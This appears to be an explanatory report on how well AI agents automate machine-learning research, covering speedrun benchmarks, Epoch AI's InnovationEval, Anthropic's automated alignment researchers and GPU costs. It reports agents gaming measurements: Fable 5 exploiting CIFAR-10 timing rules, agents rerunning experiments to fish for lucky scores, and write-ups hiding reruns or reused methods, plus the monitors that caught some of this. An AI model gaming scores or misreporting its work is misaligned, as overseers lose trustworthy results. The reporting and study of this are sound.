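The $14,400 horizon is beyond the end of the run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress. Opus 4.8 achieved most of its speedup with the first $3,300, and GPT-5.5 with the first $2,300. The rest of each budget added almost nothing. People would have gained about 4 percent with $10,000 at METR's central price.

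METR thinks its setup was inefficient because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and ran many experiments of doubtful value. But cheaper experiments would barely have changed the horizons. Even if Opus 4.8 had reached 1.44 percent for free, its horizon would have been $3,600 at the central price of $2,500 per percent.

The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were good enough to merge into the project. These accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One of the better ideas was to spend a larger share of the steps on the last stage of training, which uses longer texts. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by measuring how long each step took. One rejected idea was to freeze part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28, a trick tuned too closely to that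 target. The maintainer called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would do little for other models.

All these horizons are for agents working alone. METR did not measure what people achieve with an agent's help, which could be better than what a person or an agent achieves alone. The agents may also have started at a disadvantage, because record 78 already contained improvements that other agents had found.

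### The apple-picking model

Cunningham, who works at METR, and Shetty had described this pattern in the spring with a simple model. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents can reach only the lowest fraction, λ, but pick those faster for the money. The share of apples left is

**λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)**

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

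Suppose agents can reach 30 percent of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. If people working alone would find 63 percent with $10,000, the model gives these results:

| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| $2,300 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| $5,000 | 39.3% | 27.5% |
| $20,000 | 86.5% | 30.0% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is $2,300. Spending another $2,300 on the agent would add only 6.5 percentage points, because most of the easy improvements have already been found. Someone who can hire both should switch to people much earlier, after about $1,080, when spending another dollar on either would yield equally many improvements.

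METR's curves flatten as the model predicts, but this is weak evidence for the model because almost any search has diminishing returns. A stronger test would be to give an agent two equally fast programs, one improved by people and the other by other agents. The model predicts that the agent will find much more to improve in the program improved by people.

Cunningham and Shetty also made rough guesses of how much human work agents could match on such problems in March 2026, ranging from about a week to a month. METR's later measurements were lower. The best AI model's horizon was $3,300, which buys 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. Cunningham and Shetty's model also assumes that research is only thinking, so it leaves out the cost of experiments, which made up most of METR's spending.

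### Other attempts, and other races

Agents had worked on the speedrun before METR's test. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), they struggled to reproduce known records even with hints. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) had more success with an adapted version of OpenEvolve, which cut the August 2025 record from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, or 1.4 percent, after about 900 programs. If every program had trained to the end, this would have taken about 350 GPU-hours, or $700 at $2 an hour, excluding compilation time and language-model fees. That looks much cheaper than METR's runs, though part of the speedup may be luck.

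By April 2026, the official history listed four records set by AI agents working with people. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but cautioned that they looked much like recent human contributions. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

A larger gain followed in June, when an automated system from the company Recursive cut the training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. The 2.8 percent speedup is worth about $7,000 of human labour at METR's price. Recursive's system also started from a faster program than METR's agents did.

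If agents are best at finding easy improvements, they should find more of them in code that fewer people have tuned. Karpathy's *autoresearch* project of March 2026 fits this prediction. He let an agent edit the training code of his own small language model, with one H100 and about five minutes per experiment. Over two days it tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. At $2 an hour, the GPU time would cost about $100 to $120. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. Most of them adjusted constants, and one kind of change just altered the random seed.

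Recursive later worked on this task too. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports reaching the previous best result 1.3 times as fast.

In a similar race, contestants train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 94 percent accuracy on a single A100 GPU. Researchers gave three models five attempts each to beat the record of 1.98 seconds, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat it. Claude Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6 percent, to 1.83 seconds, by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. People had long used this technique on ImageNet, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 race.

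The test's clock measured a 22 percent improvement for Fable 5, but part of that came from exploiting the timing rules, and the researchers had to remove it by hand. Fable 5 moved work to before the clock started, left the GPU idle for a minute so that it would cool down and run faster, and resubmitted the same program to try to get a faster machine. Agent research therefore also takes human time to check for such tricks, which neither GPU-hours nor token counts include.

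### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

The company Prime Intellect tested agents on a separate speedrun track that fixes the architecture and data. Contestants can change only the optimizer, the initial weights and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, however long each step takes.

Prime Intellect's first attempt, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), lasted two weeks in the spring. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which could read other contestants' submissions online, ran about 10,000 experiments and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This took 14,000 H200-hours, worth $28,000 at $2 an hour. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

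Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers the second, much larger attempt, which had 153 runs with 18 models. Each run had eight H200s and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human submission had reached 2,600.

| Model | Steps, best run | Share of gap closed | Days | GPU-hours |
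|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 1,670 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 557 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 | 691 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 576 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 1,171 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 211 |

Fable 5's best run used about 1,670 GPU-hours (8.7 days on eight GPUs), which would cost about $3,340 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus language-model fees. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after a day. Two discarded runs would add 384 GPU-hours.

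Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, so its progress slowed sharply but didn't stop. It also did far better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in METR's test, so METR's horizons probably understate what agents could do by August. But Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, and closing most of that gap is easier than improving the record, as METR's agents had to do, because people had already shown that large improvements were possible.

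No run found a fundamentally new method. The winning programs combined known kinds of optimizer changes, such as limiting the size of updates and averaging the weights near the end of training. Early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also suggest that agents are not yet good at inventing training methods.

### Why noise separated the models

Almost every model produced the same winning ideas. According to Prime Intellect, the better models checked more carefully which ideas had helped.

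To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times with different random seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the official target of 3.28. Prime Intellect set this margin so that a program would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. If the noise follows a bell curve, this implies that the loss from a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

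If a change really lowers the loss by 0.001 and an agent runs the old and new programs once each, the new one will still look worse about 29 percent of the time. With three runs of each, this falls to 17 percent, and with eight, to 6 percent. An agent that rejects ideas after one bad run will throw away many good ones, but an agent that always does eight runs can test only an eighth as many ideas.

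The strongest models used one training run for a first look, three for borderline results and eight only when a record seemed likely. The instructions deliberately did not mention that repeating a training run with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs can do arithmetic in different orders. In 42 of about 100 agent runs, the agent discovered this by checking the noise itself. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two programs on the same seed can reveal a small difference without extra training runs.

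Weaker models often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one run, or rejected an idea because of a crash caused by their own code. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful way of rescaling the rows of a matrix because of bugs it had introduced. Better models retested rejected ideas after changing the rest of the program, and removed earlier changes that no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Retesting one old idea late in the run saved 31 steps.

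Two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after a day, so the 10-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little. Fable 5's 194-step lead is too large to dismiss as noise. Fable 5 also ran for much longer, but Prime Intellect found that it still led when all the models had equal time, experiments or tokens.

### Ideas or experiments

One of two contributors METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across their combined 25 records, or roughly $240 to $320 per record between them. Their labour averaged 24 hours per record, worth $3,600. Compute was therefore less than a tenth of their total cost, compared with 70 to 90 percent for most of METR's agents.

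People and agents also worked differently. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours studying the model's errors and the behaviour of its attention layers before he had an idea worth testing. Tuning it took three to five hours on one H100. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, mostly different combinations of a few settings. Language-model time is cheap compared with a researcher's, so an agent can afford to test many weak ideas, but each test still costs as much as it would for a person.

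Some agents in Prime Intellect's runs tried to save GPU time by testing ideas in small simulations first. Kimi K3 used one to find new constants for Muon's repeated step that brought the strengths almost exactly to 1. But a real training run with those constants ended with a slightly higher loss than a run with the standard constants. The simulation measured the accuracy of Muon's arithmetic, which was a poor proxy for how well the model learned.

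More experiments alone would probably not have helped METR's agents much, because their progress had nearly stopped well before the money ran out. Trying hundreds of small variations is affordable only because the NanoGPT model trains so quickly. At $2 per GPU-hour, 650 training runs of a minute and a half on eight GPUs cost about $260. Fully training the 185-million-parameter language model in Meta's Population Evolution search takes an estimated 76 hours on one H200, so 650 runs would cost about $99,000 at the same rate.

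## AI agents asked to invent a training method

On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents mostly recombined known techniques, and extra spending brought smaller and smaller gains. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested agents on more open-ended research. The research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one, and the better agent achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. In a study led by Princeton researchers, agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Anthropic reported that its agents did much better, beating the proposals of experienced safety researchers in about six hours at roughly $4 an hour per agent. However, those agents could test an idea in half an hour, and their task left plenty of room for improvement.

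### SDPO, the method to match

Epoch AI's InnovationEval test is about post-training, the stage in which developers refine a language model that has already learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

In GRPO, the standard method that SDPO tries to improve on, a model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them, often just as right or wrong. Training then makes all the tokens in an answer more or less likely, depending on

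**A = r − r̄**

where r is the answer's score and r̄ is the average score for that question. Every token gets the same credit, and if all the answers fail, A is zero and the model learns nothing.

SDPO gives the model its own answer again, along with feedback such as an error message or a correct answer from the same batch. The model doesn't write anything new. The method only calculates how likely each token *t* would have been if the model had known the feedback:

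**Aₜ = log [P(t | question, feedback) / P(t | question)]**

Both probabilities also depend on the preceding tokens. If a token's probability falls from 60 percent to 15 percent once the model has the feedback, its A is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. A stays near zero for tokens unrelated to the mistake.

On programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8 percent accuracy with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent, though GRPO did better in biology.

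### What 3,000 GPU-hours produced

The agents in InnovationEval were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. They had no internet access and started from a strong existing method. Each agent's GPU time was worth $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A science or tool-use run by Hübotter and colleagues took about six hours on four GPUs, so the budget would have covered about 125 runs of that size.

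Owen generously credits Sol's method with 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and the figure drops to 15 percent after comparing scores at similar training times and counting only the legitimate part of the improvement. If SDPO's full gain were the 7.6 points it achieved on programming problems, 15 percent would be 1.1 points. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved about 2 percent of SDPO's gain, which Owen treats as no improvement.

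Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's technology can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. It is unclear how much this affected its InnovationEval result, and Fable 5 was the best model in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests.

### How reruns inflated the scores

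When the agents stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave even a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. According to Owen, their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had built on.

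Reporting the best of several reruns can inflate a score. If a method has no effect and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, then on average a single run will show no gain, but the best of five will appear to gain about 1.2 points and the best of 20 about 1.9.

Measuring a small gain reliably can also take a lot of compute. At 24 GPU-hours per run, 40 reruns, the minimum METR used on the speedrun, would take 960 GPU-hours, almost a third of an InnovationEval budget. A larger budget would have made it easier to confirm a small gain, but these agents were using reruns to find lucky scores, and they seem to have been limited more by a lack of good ideas than by GPU time.

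### Models that already knew the answer

Newer models came out before Epoch AI published its results, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Testing them shows how well agents can implement an existing idea.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also gave the original Fable 5 the full text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the published result.

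Execution was therefore also a limit. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO trained much more stably with two refinements: slowing the changes to the version of the model that sees the feedback, and using a different measure of the distance between the two versions. An implementation without them might well look like a failure. If that happened to Fable 5.1, more experiments would have helped only if it had used them to fix the method.

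SDPO is only one method, so an agent that achieves 15 percent of its gain might achieve all of another published method's gain, or none of it. InnovationEval's comparison with a finished paper is also harsh, because researchers discard many failed ideas before publishing a successful one. A human researcher given the same code, 3,000 GPU-hours and no starting idea might also fail to match the paper.

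An earlier benchmark, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), covers more methods but with older models and smaller budgets. It uses the code from five award-winning or highlighted 2025 papers, with each paper's new method removed. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with $10 to $20 in model fees and up to 24 hours on one GPU. The agent beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours, so more time would probably not have helped much.

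The one successful run, on explaining predictions from time series, also beat the human researchers' solution. When a program can score the results, repeating a $20 attempt until one works may be worth the money. But none of the 12 runs on the other four tasks succeeded, so it is hard to predict which tasks repetition will help with.

### Two unpublished research questions

InnovationEval gave agents a number to improve. Much research has no such number, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of research by giving them the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a pretrained model for tables of data could detect that new data differ from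 the data it was given before.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 in model credits, GPU credits for experiments and full internet access. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six. The people who wrote the human papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale of 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the data-shift paper a 1, both clear rejections.

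The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' early ideas.

They then abandoned those hypotheses too quickly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The data-shift agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based mostly on data with artificial shifts, and concluded that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The reviewers also criticised hand-picked data and writing so dense that they struggled to tell what the agents had found.

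AI reviewers warned the agents about many of the same problems, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool.

These two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World, so more money would not have helped them. Kirgis and colleagues think extra time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. The model's reasoning did help, since trial runs with it switched off produced much worse papers.

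The evidence is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested on the data-shift question with different software. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and most of it was gone before it began testing a candidate at scale. Either a larger budget or better planning might have allowed a stronger experiment. The researchers found mostly the same weaknesses, although Sol found a dataset with real shifts.

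Sol was also more honest in this study than in InnovationEval. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the Opus agents either, and those agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The type of task may explain the difference between the two studies, because rerunning an experiment can easily raise a score but does little to convince a reviewer. However, the comparison includes very few runs.

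Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both tests a quarter of the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers. The human authors had also spent months on their own versions and used far more GPU time. The core team acknowledges that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Still, the papers were far below the standard for acceptance, and the team published the reviews so others can check its judgement.

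The agents in this study at least started with a good question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) identifies choosing questions that matter as its agents' weakest point. Those agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers without human research guidance. AI reviewers rated the papers favourably or as borderline for a workshop, but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty.

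### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best results come from an August 2026 report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, also based on Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, then received a score based on three to five benchmarks:

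**share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)**

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also had to pass tests of general ability.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. However, on three of the seven, no human proposal both passed the ability tests and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

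The researchers also could not use results to improve their proposals, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore don't consider this a direct comparison, and note that taking the best of 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result. In an earlier Anthropic study, by contrast, two researchers spent seven days refining known ways for a weak model to train a stronger one and closed 23 percent of the performance gap. Agents closed 97 percent after five more days.

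Anthropic's summary of the August report makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. On deception, it compares the 85 percent of the gap that the agents closed with the 20 percent that people closed. The agents' figure is for their best method, averaged over several runs, while the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

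The improvements seem to be real. For all ten behaviours, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had not used, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the methods may make models worse at following precise instructions. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so the methods passed. However, if the methods had no effect on this ability and the errors were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

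Ideas were not the main limit in this study, since agents that started from a human researcher's proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction. On flattery, 98 percent of the methods used the same published technique. Scores kept rising as the agents tried more variations, so compute for extra experiments helped.

The agents also had more room to improve on their starting point than those in InnovationEval. Chen and colleagues chose models that still behaved badly on the benchmarks, which published techniques can improve considerably. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a strong training method, and published techniques may offer no further gains there.

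Some of the Anthropic agents cheated too. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent), and 26 of those were reruns in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The agents had to describe each method before training, and another model checked that the code matched the description. These safeguards and the hidden benchmark made it much harder for an agent to benefit from an inflated score.

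### What $4 an hour leaves out

The $4 per agent-hour covers only the language model behind each agent. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, which cost $960. Over that time, 150 half-hour training runs use 75 GPU-hours, which add $150 at $2 an hour. Reserving a GPU for each agent for the full 48 hours would raise the GPU cost to $480.

| Costs included | Dollars per agent-hour |
|---|---|
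| Language model only | 4.00 |
| Language model and GPU time for training | 4.60 |
| Language model and a reserved GPU | 6.00 |
| Language model and training, Anthropic's earlier study | 22 |
| Human researcher's pay | 150 |

The GPU figures leave out the human work of choosing and checking the benchmarks, and any extra hardware used to score the methods. It is unclear whether the $4 covers the other models that surveyed the literature and checked the agents' code.

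Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $6 an hour each cost $192, much less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. These figures exclude GPU costs, but that matters less to the comparison than the fact that the researchers could not revise their proposals.

This price depends on half-hour training runs. If each of the 150 methods needed 24 GPU-hours, like one of the SDPO runs, training would cost $7,200, while the agents' language-model fees would still be $960. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to train an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Training a model of that size probably costs far more than running the agent. Chen and colleagues also expect that some serious failures will appear only during days of work and that testing a fix will therefore require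 many long runs.

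## What past searches would cost on 2026 hardware, and who can pay

On H100 chips rented in late 2026, Zoph and Le's 2016 search would cost between $6,000 and $160,000. The range is wide because small networks may not be able to use most of a modern chip's speed. A well-funded university laboratory could afford even the upper figure. A search that shares weights now costs a few dollars. Testing an improvement meant for the largest language models is far more expensive. At today's prices, one run at a thousandth of the scale of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.8 million.

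### Re-pricing the 2016 search

The usual figure for the search is 22,400 GPU-days on Nvidia's K40. At its base clock speed, a K40 performs at most 4.29 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the most the search could have performed is

**22,400 days × 86,400 seconds × 4.29 × 10¹² ≈ 8.3 × 10²¹ operations**

The real number was lower because GPUs rarely run at their peak. But if a newer chip ran at the same fraction of its own peak, the fraction would cancel out, leaving only the ratio of the two peaks.

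The peak speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, depends on the type of arithmetic. Its matrix units perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion, which applies only when half the weights in a network are zero.) For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the peak is 67 trillion. The speed of some work depends instead on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and the K40 read 288 billion.

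H100 rental prices vary too. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of completed rentals and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates.

| What limits the speed | H100 speed relative to K40 | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 230 | 2,300 | $6,400 | $8,200 |
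| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 15.6 | 34,400 | $94,000 | $121,000 |
| Reading memory | 11.6 | 46,200 | $127,000 | $163,000 |

All these costs would halve if the search lasted 14 days instead of 28. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's price for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance as $5.97 per GPU-hour. At that price, the search would cost more than twice as much as at $2.74.

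### Why small networks waste modern chips

GPU arithmetic has sped up much more than memory has. A K40 could perform about 15 operations in the time it took to read one byte. An H100 can perform about 295 with its matrix units, so a layer that does fewer than 295 operations per byte leaves those units waiting for data.

Memory bandwidth would limit the H100's speed on many of the layers in the 2016 search. For example, a layer with 3 × 3 filters might turn 36 channels into 36 channels, where a channel is one number per position in the image. At each position, this layer performs 2 × 9 × 36 × 36 = 23,328 operations. In 16-bit arithmetic it reads at least 72 bytes and writes 72, which makes at most 162 operations per byte, so the H100 can reach at most 55 percent of its peak speed. The smallest layer the controller could choose, with 24 filters of size 1 × 1, performs only 12 operations per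 byte and would reach about 4 percent.

A GPU also takes a few microseconds to start each operation. This delay hardly mattered on a K40, which would have needed at least 700 microseconds to run the 36-channel layer on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images. An H100 at full speed would finish the same layer in three microseconds, so starting the operation could take as long as the calculation itself.

Running several candidates on one chip recovers some of the lost time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12 on a K40, and Nvidia lets users split the chip into as many as seven parts. Architecture search can use these parts well because candidates can train independently. But sharing a chip doesn't help with layers that are already limited by how fast memory supplies data. A careful engineer using 16-bit arithmetic could probably run the 2016 search for well under $94,000, but probably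 not for as little as $6,400.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues used cloud prices of up to $1.46 an hour for a P100, which performs roughly 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second. At that price, the 2016 search would have cost about $340,000. At the advertised H100 price, it would cost $121,000 if only ordinary 32-bit speed is usable, or $8,200 if the matrix units run as efficiently as the older chips did. Seven years of hardware progress therefore made this search between 3 and 41 times cheaper, with most of the potential saving coming from low-precision arithmetic.

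The general trend falls inside that range. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the price of reaching a fixed score on AI benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of compute. They appear to be comparing exponential rates, since simply dividing 13 by their multiple for lithium batteries (18) would mean that batteries were getting more expensive. On that reading, the price of compute falls by a factor of

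**13^(1/6) ≈ 1.53 per year**

or about 20-fold over seven years.

Better methods have saved far more. AmoebaNet's search used a seventh of the 2016 search's GPU time on the same chips, and would now cost about $13,000 at ordinary 32-bit speed. ENAS took 0.45 days on a GTX 1080 Ti, which is about 2.6 times as fast as a K40. Adjusted for the chip, that is about 19,000 times less compute than the 2016 search used. It would now cost about $5. ENAS was also less reliable, because sharing weights between candidates often produces a poor ranking of them.

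Faster training recipes reduce the compute a search needs, even without weight sharing. In the public CIFAR-10 race, the human record for reaching 94 percent accuracy was 1.98 seconds on one A100. Contestants had tuned that recipe to one particular network, so the 12,800 candidates from the 2016 search could not all train that quickly. If they could, the whole search would take seven hours on one A100, and even if each candidate took a hundred times as long, it would take about 29 GPU-days.

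### Rental prices rose in 2026

H100 rents rose for much of the year before this October, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The increase would have added about $22,000 to the cost of the 32-bit version of the 2016 search. Chips for rent by the hour had sold out, and customers who had them were keeping them.

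Prices were still volatile in the autumn. The Korean news site iNews24 reported that the H100 price on Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, and linked the rise to a shortage of newer chips. The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices*.

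Newer chips don't necessarily make small searches cheaper. On Ornn, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100. The B200 is more than twice as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic but less than 20 percent faster in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a search that can't use the matrix units well could cost more on the newer chip.

Memory chips became scarce over the same period. SemiAnalysis attributes the higher prices of memory, fibre-optic cable and GPU rental to the same surge in demand for AI. Higher memory prices also make new servers more expensive, which may let owners of existing GPUs charge more, but it is unclear how much of the rise in rental prices this explains.

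By early December, parts of the market had started to weaken. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), Elon Musk says that smaller clusters without fast connections are getting cheaper, while large clusters with fast connections are getting much more expensive. His company rents out GPUs, so he has an interest in their price.

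If Musk is right, the split favours the early stages of a search. Small candidates can train on separate machines that don't need to communicate, so a search can use the clusters that are getting cheaper. Training one large model requires the other kind, with fast connections between GPUs, because the GPUs must constantly exchange results.

### Capacity is growing quickly, but demand is growing faster

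Rents rose even though chipmakers were adding capacity quickly. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

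Those figures are for new chips. Total installed computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate. It had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all of it could work on the 2016 search at once, the 34,400 H100-hours would take about eight seconds.

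Capacity for running AI models has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 4.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier, while their 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. This should make it easier to write candidates than to train them. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Part of that demand comes from AI research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month.

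### Universities and companies

Universities once owned a much larger share of the best machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, reports that companies' share of the systems' total computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The computing power of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between the two doubles about every two years.

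Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

A typical academic group has far less computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers from 35 institutions about the GPUs they could use, and only about one in ten had access to H100s. The sample is small and two years old, so it is a poor guide to current access. A group with eight H100s of its own would need about six months to run the 32-bit version of the 2016 search.

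Khandelwal and colleagues also found that university groups can do more than many people assume. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. They estimated that, with better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days. Liu, An and colleagues confirmed their linear-attention design on models of close to this size, so a university group could run a similar test, though training the four architectures one after another would take months.

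Public programmes lend larger machines. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, giving researchers time on government and company systems. In Britain, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each containing a GPU similar to an H100. The whole machine could repeat the 2016 search in a little over six hours, but an individual project gets only a small part of it.

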